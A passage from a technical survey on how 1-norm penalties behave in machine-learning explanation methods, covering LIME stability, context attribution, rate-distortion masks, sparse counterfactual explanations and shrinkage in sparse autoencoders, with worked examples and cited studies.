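Because LIME draws its altered copies at random, two runs on the same prediction can select different features. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the lasso path switched on and 1,000 copies per run, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of five that share two features have an index of 0.25. The table shows the average index over all pairs among 20 runs, for explanations with five features.

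| Model and prediction | Inputs | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer | 30 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis, patient 1 | 600 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis, patient 2 | 600 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The recurrent network predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 hours. Two explanations of the same prediction typically shared at most two of their five features, so a doctor who ran LIME twice would have seen mostly different reasons.

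S-LIME makes the choice of features more stable by adding perturbed copies of the input. Before a feature enters the lasso path, S-LIME compares the two candidates that best match the residual and tests whether the better one would probably still match better in a new sample. If not, it estimates how many copies the test needs and starts again. The random error in a match shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many copies. When two features matter equally, no number of copies is enough, and S-LIME stops at a set limit, which was 10,000 copies for the random forest and 100,000 for the network.

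Most of the instability therefore came from too few samples. Zhou and colleagues also attribute some of it to the lasso's tendency to select false features early, but they note that forward selection needs the same kind of remedy, so LIME's default rule does not avoid the problem. Stable explanations can still be wrong, and the sepsis network had no list of true features to check them against. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network.

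Comparing the lasso with an exact search on the same altered copies would show how much the 1-norm contributes to such errors. The available evidence comes from ordinary regression. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) gives an example using community statistics such as land area, immigration and vacant housing. The lasso explained 25% of the variance, a fit that penalized the exact number of features explained 81%, and least squares explained 84%. Part of the lasso's shortfall may come from shrinkage, which LIME's refit would remove. Community statistics are also strongly correlated, while an explainer's switches barely are, so the gap for LIME or ContextCite is probably much smaller.

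### Two sentences that state the same fact

Uncorrelated switches do not help if the model's response is not additive. Suppose two sentences in a context state the same fact, and the model repeats it if it sees at least one of them. The response scores 1 if the model repeats the fact and 0 otherwise. When the explainer removes each sentence with probability 1/2, the best linear fit has a weight of 0.5 for each sentence and an intercept of 0.25.

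| Sentences kept | Actual response | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| one | 1 | 0.75 |
| both | 1 | 1.25 |

The fit predicts that removing one sentence from the full context lowers the output by 0.5, but the output doesn't change. If $m$ sentences state the fact, each one matters only when all the others are missing, so its weight is $1/2^{m-1}$, or about 0.06 for five sentences. A penalty far too small to remove a single sentence with a weight of 1 can then remove all five, so the explanation omits the fact.

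The 1-norm doesn't cause this problem. Because the switches are uncorrelated, best subset selection would rank the sentences in the same order and fit the same kind of linear model. LIME can make the problem worse by giving more weight to copies close to the original. Those copies seldom lack both sentences, so a fit that counts only close copies gives both sentences coefficients near zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues say their method is likely to fail on repeated information. They recommend leaving a few ablations out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict the effects of those ablations. They also describe statements that depend on the context only through an earlier part of the response. For example, if the model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, removing the source sentence may not affect the second statement, because the model can work out the age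 from the birth year it already wrote.

More recent work measures effects in other ways. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough, under a stability assumption, to approximate the effect of removing each passage alone, for all passages at once. If two sentences state the same fact, even the exact effects would both be zero, because removing one leaves the other. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues score each passage by the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides. Their example is two people who give the same directions to a café, where the explanation should credit one and ignore the repetition. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero under their definition, so neither person would get credit.

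Another approach is to look for relations between passages. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) fits a linear model that also tracks how uncertain its weights are. In one example with 11 passages, the uncertainties of two passages about the same plant had a correlation of 0.18. The paper interprets this as a sign that one passage could substitute for the other, but the correlation is weak and comes from a single example.

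*ProxySPEX* (2025) adds interactions, terms that depend on several features together, which solves the two-sentence case exactly. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 for a sentence that is present and 0 otherwise, the response is $z_1 + z_2 - z_1z_2$, and the negative last term shows that the sentences are redundant. In a case study with images, the method identified groups of very similar training examples in this way. However, interactions make the search larger, since 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs, and the explanation longer.

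### Masks and Rate-Distortion Explanation

A mask does not need a linear surrogate. It specifies which parts of the input to keep, and the search runs the network itself on the masked input. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, define the task as finding the smallest set $S$ of inputs that nearly fixes the network's score when random values replace the rest. If $\Phi(x)$ is the score on the original input and $y$ is the input after this replacement, the error is the expected distortion

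$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\big)^2\right].$$

This search is harder than the linear one. For inputs that are 0 or 1, Macdonald and colleagues show that deciding whether a set of at most $k$ inputs keeps the decision with a given probability is complete for a class of problems believed to be much harder than NP. Even checking one set is hard, because it involves counting the possible replacements that leave the decision unchanged. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest one than the full set of inputs is. These are worst-case results for logical circuits, which neural networks of moderate size can reproduce.

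Their method, Rate-Distortion Explanation, therefore relaxes the problem. Each input $i$ gets a mask value $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the network sees a blend of the original value $x_i$ and a random value $n_i$:

$$y_i = s_i x_i + (1 - s_i)\,n_i, \qquad \min_{s \in [0,1]^d} \; D(s) + \lambda\|s\|_1.$$

If the mask contains only zeros and ones, its 1-norm is the number of inputs kept. If the entries can take any value from 0 to 1, the 1-norm is the convex envelope of the number of nonzero entries. If $\Phi$ were linear, $D$ would be a convex quadratic function of the mask, and the problem would be a lasso with bounds on the weights.

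A deep network makes $D$ non-convex. Macdonald and colleagues run gradient descent from a mask set to 0.2 everywhere and stop at a stationary point, where no small change lowers the objective to first order. A different starting point could lead to a different mask. The theorems about the 1-norm assume a linear model, so they can't be used to tell whether either mask contains the right pixels. Computing $D$ exactly is also usually infeasible, so the method approximates the distribution of the random values as Gaussian and passes its mean and variance through the network layer by layer.

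### Masks that keep half of a feature

Even if the search finds the global minimum, fractional values can make the result misleading. Suppose the score is $\sqrt{s_1} + \sqrt{s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are mask values that may sum to at most 1. The best relaxed mask sets both values to one half, for a score of $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$. A mask of zeros and ones can keep only one feature and scores 1.

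The relaxed mask has a 1-norm of 1 but two nonzero entries, so it exceeds a budget of one feature. Rounding does not fix this, because keeping both features scores 2 but uses twice the budget, and keeping neither scores 0. With 100 such features, the relaxed search would set every value to 0.01 and reach a score of 10, although no single feature can score more than 1.

This spreading raises the score because the square root rises fastest near zero. Its slope at zero is infinite, so a penalty can shrink a feature's value but never make it zero. For example, maximising $\sqrt{s} - \lambda s$ gives $s = 1/(4\lambda^2)$ when $\lambda$ is at least 1/2. The corner of the 1-norm, which removes features in the lasso, therefore removes none here. If the score were $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, splitting the budget equally would give 0.5 and keeping one feature would give 1, so the relaxed search would select a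 single feature.

An image network may behave like the square root if it recognises a faint outline almost as well as a full one. A mask can then let a little of many pixels through, so the network recognises the object from a faint, noisy version of the whole picture, without the mask identifying a small region that is enough on its own. Learned on-off gates, which push mask values towards 0 or 1, are one way to discourage such masks.

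### An explicit budget

Like the lasso, the penalised version needs a search over $\lambda$ to produce a mask of a given size. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) instead sets a budget $k$ and uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to minimise $D(s)$ subject to $\|s\|_1 \le k$, with all mask values between 0 and 1.

Each step computes how fast the distortion would fall if each mask value rose. It then builds a mask with ones at the $k$ inputs where the distortion would fall fastest and zeros elsewhere, using fewer ones if raising some of those values would not help. The current mask moves part of the way towards this new one. It stays within the budget because the average of two masks that meet the budget also meets it. The algorithm still finds only a stationary point, since the network remains non-convex.

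Macdonald and colleagues describe $k$ as the number of relevant features, but $k$ limits only the sum of the mask values. For example, the average of the masks $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is allowed when $k = 1$ even though it has two nonzero entries. They also caution that individual mask values often mean little and that the ranking of the inputs matters more.

Their test starts from a random image, restores the original pixels in this order, from most to least relevant, and records how quickly the network's score approaches its original value. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the 2019 method already reduced the distortion faster than LIME, SHAP and several methods based on gradients or on passing scores back through the network. On colour photographs of 150,528 values each, its distortion fell fastest when few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better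 later.

The masks with an explicit budget worked well at the budget they were made for and less well at others. Averaging masks for several budgets corrected this, and on the photographs the averaged masks beat the 2019 version throughout. On the digits, Frank-Wolfe did slightly better than projected gradient descent, which enforces the same budget. On the photographs, it did considerably better until about 40% of the values were in place. A variant that searches directly for the best order did best on the digits, but it required too much computation for the photographs.

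The test favours these methods because it measures nearly the same distortion that they minimise. But it restores whole pixels, so a mask that succeeds only by letting a little of every pixel through should score badly. The good results suggest that fractional values did not ruin the pixel ranking on these images. They do not show how close the selected sets were to the smallest possible ones, because finding those would require an exact search, which is infeasible at this size.

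## Does the smallest total change alter the fewest features?

Counterfactual explanations that minimise the total change needed to alter a decision often change few features, but not always the fewest. This can happen even with a linear score, because a feature that raises the score quickly may have a small permitted range. If a linear score has to pass a single threshold, dividing each change by the feature's permitted range ensures that the smallest total change also alters the fewest features. This may not hold for other models or under further constraints.

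### Distance in the law-school data

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, note that methods differ mainly in how they define the "closest" input with another outcome. Wachter and colleagues use a weighted 1-norm. Let $w$ hold the change in each feature, so that the altered input is $x + w$, and let $y'$ be the desired output. They minimise

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x+w) - y'\big)^2 + \sum_i \frac{|w_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}.$$

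Here $\lambda$ multiplies the error instead of the penalty, and they raise it until the output is close enough to $y'$. The median absolute deviation, $\mathrm{MAD}_i$, is the median distance of a feature's values from their own median. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200 thousand pounds, the median is 30, the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170, and the MAD is 10. The standard deviation is about 69, mostly because of the one large income. Dividing by the MAD makes the distance independent of units, and changes count for less in features that vary a lot between people. The division fails for a feature that is either 0 or 1, because the MAD is then zero unless both values are equally common.

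Wachter and colleagues compared three distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they searched for the closest input for which the network predicts an average first-year grade. The table shows the resulting grade average and exam score for two white students, whose race stayed the same.

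| Distance | Student with 3.1 and 39.0 | Student with 2.7 and 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | 1.5 and 38.4 | 8.4 and 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.0 and 34.0 | 2.9 and 34.1 |
| 1-norm, each change divided by the MAD | 3.1 and 34.0 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

Without scaling, the search made absurd changes to the grade average, which has a much smaller range than the exam score. One student would have needed an average of $-1.6$. With scaling, the absurd values disappeared, but the search still changed every student's grade average by 0.1 or 0.2, because the squared penalty for a small change is tiny. With the 1-norm, the search didn't change any of the five grade averages.

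These results depend on a correction to how the search handled race, which the data record as 0 for white and 1 for black. At first the search treated race as a continuous number, so even with the 1-norm it returned values such as 0.1, and four of the five counterfactuals altered two features. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again at 1, and kept the closer result. The three white students needed only a different exam score. The two black students needed a higher exam score and a change of race to white. A larger rise in the exam score alone might have been enough for them, but a search for the smallest distance doesn't check this.

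A counterfactual that changes race shows that the prediction depends on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction is independent of race. Their explanations for white students never include a change of race, although the same network produced those students' predictions. A counterfactual lists changes that are enough to alter the decision, so it can leave out features that the model uses.

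### Limits on how far a feature can change

If a linear score has to rise by a certain amount and the features can change without limit, minimising the 1-norm changes only the feature that raises the score most per unit of change, unless features tie. No explanation can change fewer features. When the features have limits, minimising the 1-norm can change more features than necessary. Suppose the score has to rise by 6 and three features can change as follows.

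| Feature | Rise per unit | Largest change | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Minimising the plain 1-norm first changes the features that raise the score most per unit. It changes A and C by 1 unit each, which raises the score by 5.5, and B by 0.25 units for the remaining 0.5. The total change is 2.25 units across all three features. Minimising the count changes only B, by 3 units, because no other feature can raise the score by 6 on its own.

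Dividing by the MAD can give either answer. It selects B alone only if B's MAD is more than 1.5 times A's and more than 1.25 times C's. The MAD measures how much people differ from each other, while the limits depend on where this applicant stands.

A search can also penalise both the total change and the number of changed features. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) minimises the 1-norm plus $\lambda$ for each changed feature. In the example, minimising this sum changes all three features if $\lambda$ is below 0.25, A by 1 unit and B by 1.5 units if $\lambda$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and B alone if $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

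### The exact problem and its relaxation

To minimise the number of changes exactly, give each feature an on-off variable $z_i$ that must be 1 if the feature changes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,\,z}\quad & z_A + z_B + z_C \\
\text{subject to}\quad & 3w_A + 2w_B + 2.5w_C \ge 6, \\
& 0 \le w_A \le z_A, \quad 0 \le w_B \le 4z_B, \quad 0 \le w_C \le z_C, \\
& z_A, z_B, z_C \in \{0, 1\}.
\end{aligned}$$

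This is a mixed-integer program because the changes can take any value within their limits, while the on-off variables must be 0 or 1. The constraint $w_B \le 4z_B$ keeps B fixed unless $z_B$ is 1.

As with the switches in the Stanford slides, letting each $z_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 turns the objective into

$$w_A + \frac{w_B}{4} + w_C.$$

This is a 1-norm with each change divided by its permitted range, and it is the convex envelope of the count within these limits. Raising the score by 1 now adds 0.33 to the norm if A changes, 0.4 if C changes and only 0.125 if B changes. The relaxed problem therefore changes B alone, by 3 units, which gives a norm of 0.75. This value is a lower bound on the count, so every valid explanation changes at least one feature, and changing B alone is optimal.

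### Why dividing by the range attains the smallest count

The example works because of a general result. Suppose moving feature $i$ in the helpful direction raises the score by $g_i > 0$ per unit, and let $M_i$ be the furthest it can move that way. Feature $i$ can then add at most $G_i = g_iM_i$ to the score. If the features are numbered so that $G_1 \ge G_2 \ge \dots$, any $k$ of them together add at most $G_1 + \dots + G_k$. The smallest number of features that can raise the score by the required amount $R$ is therefore the first $k$ for which this sum reaches $R$.

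Let $t_i = w_i/M_i$ be the share of its range that feature $i$ uses. The range-weighted problem is then

$$\min_t \; \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i G_i t_i \ge R, \quad 0 \le t_i \le 1.$$

Suppose a solution changes feature $j$ while another feature $i$ with a larger $G_i$ still has room. Lowering $t_j$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ and raising $t_i$ by $\epsilon G_j/G_i$ leaves the score the same. The total falls because $G_j/G_i$ is below 1, so the solution was not optimal. An optimal solution therefore uses the full range of the features with the largest $G_i$ before it touches the others:

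$$t_1 = \dots = t_{k-1} = 1, \qquad t_k = \frac{R - G_1 - \dots - G_{k-1}}{G_k},$$

with zeros for the rest. Since $k-1$ features are not enough to reach $R$, $t_k$ is above zero. The solution changes exactly $k$ features, the smallest possible count.

Several solutions can tie for the smallest total change. If two features can each add 8 to the score and it has to rise by 6, splitting the change between them can give the same total as changing only one. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, returns a corner of the allowed region. At a corner, at most one feature uses only part of its range, so the solution still changes the fewest features. Other solvers may return a split.

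The proof also shows that this problem can be solved without an optimiser, by sorting the features by $G_i$ and taking them from the top until they reach $R$. Minimising the plain 1-norm amounts to sorting them by $g_i$ instead, and minimising Wachter and colleagues' distance amounts to sorting them by $g_i\,\mathrm{MAD}_i$.

The range has to be the room this person has left to change each feature. Suppose A, B and C each span 4 units in the data, but the applicant is within 1 unit of the top on A and C. Dividing by the span in the data treats all three features alike, so the search changes all three, as the plain 1-norm does. Virgolin and Fracaros divide by this kind of overall span in their experiments. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) lets the user set limits for each person, such as allowing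 age to rise by at most five years but not to fall. It uses the limits to restrict the search and does not divide by them.

### Non-linear models and further constraints

The proof relies on each feature adding to the score at a constant rate. Suppose instead that there are two features, and for each, the first half of its range adds 5 to the score and the second half adds only 1. Changing one feature across its full range raises the score by 6, for a total change of 1. Changing one feature by half its range and the other by a tenth also raises the score by 6, but the total change is only 0.6. Minimizing the range-weighted 1-norm therefore changes two features when one would be enough. Such diminishing returns are common in practice. For example, paying off the first part of a debt may help an applicant more than paying off the rest.

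A second constraint can have the same effect in a linear model. Suppose a lender requires both a credit score and an affordability score to rise by 6. Over its full range, feature 1 adds 6 to both scores, feature 2 adds 20 to the credit score only, and feature 3 adds 20 to the affordability score only. Changing feature 1 alone requires its full range, a total weighted change of 1, while moving features 2 and 3 by 30% of their ranges gives a total of 0.6. Minimizing the weighted 1-norm therefore again changes two features instead of one. With many such constraints, the task of finding the fewest changes includes covering problems like the one in Natarajan's proof, so a fast method that solves every case is very unlikely.

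Constraints can also link features. In the lender example, total pay has to rise whenever salary does, so the limits on one depend on the other. A search without this constraint may return a salary higher than total pay. With the constraint, a raise changes both features, and the search's designer has to decide whether to count it as one change or two.

### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) minimise the number of changed features directly in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*. Their Sparse Explanation Value is the smallest number of features that must switch to reference values to reverse the decision. The reference is a typical input with the opposite decision, such as an average accepted applicant. Each feature either keeps its value or takes the reference value, so $p$ features give $2^p$ combinations. The search tries all single switches,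 then all pairs, and so on, until one reverses the decision. For a linear score, the result is the count from the proof above, with each helpful feature's change limited to its distance from the reference value.

On German credit data with 20 features, the average number of switches needed was 1.29 for a logistic regression trained with a 1-norm penalty, 1.74 for one trained with a squared penalty, and 1.58 for both a neural network and boosted decision trees. Exact search is fast when so few switches are enough. For boosted trees, it typically took 0.014 seconds per applicant on these data and 0.16 seconds on home-equity loan data, where about four switches were needed on average.

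Sun and colleagues also compared methods on boosted trees that predict reoffending from seven features. Switching features to the reference in order of LIME or SHAP importance required switching about half of them on average. DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals close to the input, needed fewer switches, but more than the exact search. For one person, DiCE found that raising the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5 would change the prediction to "will not reoffend". The exact search instead lowered the number of prior crimes from 2 to 1. Sun and colleagues call DiCE's answer nonsensical. It is useless as advice but describes the model accurately, and an auditor would want to know that more juvenile crimes can lower the predicted risk.

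Sun and colleagues argue that the shortest route to a different decision generally changes many variables. This is true of squared distance, and minimising it in the example with features A, B and C changes them by 0.94, 0.62 and 0.78 units. The claim does not hold in general for the 1-norm, because minimising the 1-norm changes only one feature of a linear score when there are no limits.

In practice, methods based on the 1-norm can change more features than necessary. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) compared the Sparse Explanation Value with four counterfactual methods, including Wachter and colleagues', on logistic regressions. The exact search used for the Sparse Explanation Value changed the fewest features, followed by DiCE. The comparison favours the exact search, since the other methods do not aim to minimise the number of changes. Part of the difference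 may also come from the optimiser, because ordinary gradient descent seldom sets a change to exactly zero.

The same paper shows that a low count can be misleading. A lender might tell a 21-year-old that a credit history of 15 years instead of 3 would have changed the decision. This alters one feature, but the applicant would have needed credit at the age of six. A distant reference tends to produce fewer but larger switches. To reduce this problem, Sun, Wang and Rudin cluster the inputs with the opposite decision and use the centre of the nearest cluster as the reference. On three data sets, this sometimes reduced both the number of switches and the size of the largest one, so part of the apparent trade-off came from a poorly chosen reference.

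### Measuring both quantities

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, ran ten versions of counterfactual algorithms on 40 data sets, with a neural network and a random forest for each. Their own method finds the nearest training example that the model correctly puts in the other class, then copies that example's values into the input one at a time until the decision changes. At each step, one version copies the value that moves the score most, and another copies the value that moves it most per unit of distance, measured by the 1-norm with each change divided by the feature's range in the data.

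The two versions gave similar results. With neural networks, the version that targets the number of changes had an average rank of 1.42 for the number of changes and 1.86 for distance, where 1 is best. The version that targets distance had average ranks of 1.67 and 1.72, respectively. Across all ten algorithms, the ranks for the number of changes and for the 1-norm had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85.

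This agreement may overstate how often the two objectives have the same solution. An algorithm that found no counterfactual received the worst rank on both measures, which raises the correlation. Both versions of NICE also copy values from the same example, so neither can use other values to replace one large change with several small ones. The two ranks differed more for other algorithms. With neural networks, CFproto, which favours inputs that resemble the training data, ranked 4.08 for distance and 5.35 for the number of changes, while DiCE ranked 4.85 and 3.67.

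Samoilescu and colleagues measured changes to categorical and numerical features separately, using the count for categories and the 1-norm for standardised numbers. On census data about income, a version of DiCE that samples features at random changed fewer categories than their method, with an average score of 0.05 compared with 0.11. But it moved the numerical features about nine times as far, with a score of 1.76 compared with 0.19. Reporting only the number of changed categories would have made DiCE look better.

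### When total change is the better objective

A person who has to act on a counterfactual may care more about the effort it takes than about the number of changes. Brughmans and colleagues point out that a raise of \$200 and a raise of \$10,000 both count as one change, although the smaller one is clearly easier to obtain. Virgolin and Fracaros defend the 1-norm by arguing that the effort for each feature grows in proportion to the change and that the efforts for independent features add up. They also include the number of changes because people can work on only a few things at once, even if changing fewer features takes more effort in total. Evidence on what people prefer is limited, but Brughmans and colleagues cite studies in which preferences depended on the context and some users preferred more complex explanations.

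Total change also suits someone who is checking their file for mistakes. Wachter and colleagues note that the 1-norm corresponds to independent errors with a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are less likely than small ones. The closest counterfactual is then the most probable set of errors that would have altered the decision. But if mistakes are rare and can be of any size, as when someone enters a figure in the wrong column, the most probable set is roughly the one with the fewest wrong entries.

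The count has an advantage when a planned change falls short. Virgolin and Fracaros prove that if a counterfactual minimises their combined objective, any setback in the features being changed undoes the new decision, because the solution lies right at the threshold. In the worked example, changing B by 2.9 units instead of 3 leaves the score short. Adding a safety margin increases the 1-norm but not the count, which is the same for any change in B between 3 and 4 units.

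Virgolin and Fracaros simulated such setbacks on five data sets. They scored each change by giving equal weight to the range-weighted total and the share of features changed. Recovering from setbacks typically raised the total score to between 5 and 10 times the original, and in some cases to more than 100 times. Counterfactuals that allowed for setbacks in advance scored between 1 and 7 times as much as the original. A person could always make up for a setback in a feature they were already changing, but if a feature that was supposed to stay fixed moved, the original goal could become unreachable, as when inflation rises and a bank stops granting certain loans. Because the score combines the total and the share, these figures don't show which of the two is more robust.

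The weights that help the 1-norm find the fewest feature changes may also be wrong for measuring effort. In the worked example, dividing by the permitted range makes 3 units of B count as a smaller change than 1 unit of A, because B's range is wider. If every unit takes a month of work, changing B alone takes three months, while changing all three features takes two and a quarter. An applicant in a hurry would prefer to change all three. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, so a lender could offer both options.

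## What does an L1 penalty do to the features of a sparse autoencoder?

An L1 penalty (a penalty on the 1-norm) makes the activations of a sparse autoencoder's latents too small. This follows from the penalty itself, and experiments on toy networks and language models confirm it. Some latents also never fire, and some learned directions match no true feature. Both problems occur in autoencoders without the penalty too, so the 1-norm is at most one of several causes.

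### The loss, term by term

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder has a direction and an activation, which is the direction's weight in the sum that approximates a layer's activation vector $x$ for one token. An encoder computes all the activations in one pass,

$$w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Vx + c),$$

where training sets the numbers in $V$ and $c$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. If the directions are the columns of the dictionary $A$, training minimises the average over many tokens of

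$$\tfrac12\|x - d - A\,w(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w(x)\|_1, \qquad \text{with } \|a_i\|_2 = 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from $x$. The offset $d$ is also learned, and it accounts for the part of $x$ that stays the same from token to token. Activations can't be negative, so their 1-norm is their sum, and the penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of activation. For one token and a fixed dictionary, finding the activations that minimize the loss is a lasso problem with non-negative weights and target $x - d$.

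The penalty would achieve nothing if the directions could have any length. Training could double every direction and halve every activation, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the 1-norm in half. Repeating this would bring the penalty toward zero without reducing the number of active latents. A penalty on the number of active latents would not need the constraint on length, because halving an activation doesn't make it zero.

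Some autoencoders let the lengths of the feature directions vary and multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this version has the same optimal solutions as the one with fixed lengths, up to scaling. Doubling a direction's length and halving its activation leaves their product unchanged, so it doesn't lower the training loss.

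### An encoder that only approximates the lasso

A lasso solver works on each input separately and adjusts the weights until they meet the optimality conditions. The encoder has to compute the correct weights in one step. It can do this if all the directions are orthogonal, because suitable choices of $V$ and $c$ then give each latent the activation $\max(a_i^\top(x-d) - \lambda,\, 0)$, which is soft thresholding for non-negative weights. But a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can't be orthogonal, so the correct activation of one latent depends on which others are active.

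The encoder cannot compute the correct activations for every input, even with just three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Every point in the plane is a sum of at most two of these directions with non-negative weights, and minimizing either the count or the 1-norm selects these weights. Latent 1 should therefore be active for every point within 120 degrees of its direction on either side, a range of 240 degrees. But a ReLU latent is active only on one side of a straight line, so far from the origin it covers at most 180 degrees. For example, if latent 1's encoder weights equal its own direction and its entry in $c$ is zero, the input $a_1 + 3a_2$ gives $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ before the ReLU. The latent then outputs 0, although its correct activation is 1.

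O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove more generally that if there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, no encoder of this form gives the right activations for all sparse inputs, even when a better method could find them. An encoder may still be accurate on most of the inputs it receives, because the theorem only rules out being right on every sparse input. In their experiments, encoders with additional layers inferred the activations of artificial data more accurately and found more interpretable features in GPT-2. The error comes from the encoder, so it would remain even if the loss penalised the number of active features instead of the L1 norm.

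### What is proved about learning the dictionary

The lasso takes its features as given, while an autoencoder learns them together with their activations, which makes the problem non-convex. Swapping two latents, along with their directions, leaves the loss unchanged. In a convex problem, the average of two optimal solutions would also be optimal, but averaging the original and swapped solutions gives both latents the same blended direction. Dorrell shows that the problem can be rewritten in convex form if the dictionary has at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ activation vectors. For a million vectors, that would be about 500 billion latents.

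Swapping latents is harmless because it only changes their order, but a non-convex problem can also have local minima with wrong directions. Mathematicians have therefore mostly studied a more modest question, whether a known dictionary used to generate the data is a local minimum, meaning that no small change to it lowers the objective. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, call such a dictionary locally identifiable.

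Geng, Wang and Wright (2011), in *On the Local Correctness of ℓ1-minimization for Dictionary Learning*, gave the first result of this kind for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. They assume that the data contain no noise and that each input uses $k$ randomly chosen features with Gaussian weights. If $k$ is at most a constant divided by the coherence, and at most a fixed share of the features, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum of the 1-norm among all dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly. The coherence limit has the same form as the bound for a known dictionary. The number of inputs must grow faster than $n^3k$, where $n$ is the number of directions.

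*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) analyses the lasso objective, which is closer to the autoencoder's loss, and allows noise and some outliers. It proves that the objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary, at a distance that is at most proportional to $\lambda$ when there is no noise. The main condition is that no direction's absolute matches with any $k$ others add up to more than 1/4. For 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0154, so the condition allows at most 16 active features, even with the best arrangement of directions.

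Wu and Yu obtain a much higher limit for dictionaries with exactly as many directions as dimensions. The true dictionary remains a local minimum as long as no more than about $1/\mu^2$ features are active on average, where $\mu$ is the coherence, and generally stops being one above that number. Sparse autoencoders nearly always have more directions than dimensions, so this limit does not apply to them.

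None of these theorems guarantees that training reaches the right local minimum. Gribonval and colleagues do not characterise the global minimum of their objective, and an earlier version of their work, *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012), describes the step from local to global results as challenging. They list one method, by Agarwal and others, that provably recovers dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. It starts with clustering, then alternates between minimising the 1-norm and updating the dictionary. But the guarantee requires that the number of active features grow no faster than the ninth root of the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 2.5 times an unspecified constant.

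Theorems about autoencoders themselves are recent and also have narrow conditions. Dorrell cites a proof by Cui and others that autoencoders recover extremely rare features if no two of the features' directions have a positive dot product. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 8,192 directions can meet this condition, a sixteenth of the 131,072 in the dictionary above. Even the right dictionary may not determine which latents should be active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries that could fit the data well and still have this problem.

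### Activations that are too small

If a feature of strength $g$ appears alone and the dictionary contains its exact direction, the best activation is $g - \lambda$, or zero if $g$ is at most $\lambda$ (soft thresholding). The decoder can't make up for this shrinkage because the direction has a fixed length. How often the feature occurs makes no difference, since it scales the error and the penalty by the same factor.

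At a given $\lambda$, positive overlap between the directions of active latents reduces shrinkage. If $k$ latents are active and every pair of their directions has the same match $\rho$, each activation shrinks by $\lambda/(1 + (k-1)\rho)$. With 22 active latents and $\rho = 0.1$, each activation shrinks by about a third of $\lambda$.

Sparse autoencoders for Pythia 70M, a small open language model, showed shrinkage in early 2024. In the first five of the model's six layers, the reconstructed vectors had on average 84–89% of their original length. Length alone is weak evidence of shrinkage, because even an ideal least-squares fit returns a vector shorter than the original. For example, a fit that reproduces 75% of the squared length has 87% of the length. But retraining the decoder without the penalty, with a scaling factor for each latent and the encoder left unchanged, raised these averages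 to 92–98%, so the penalty had caused at least roughly half of the missing length.

The same correction lowered the squared error by 9%. Replacing the language model's activations with the reconstructions made its predictions worse, and the correction removed 24% of that damage. Most of the error therefore had other causes or could not be fixed by such a simple correction. Latents that fired often needed a larger correction, which the derivation for a single feature does not predict.

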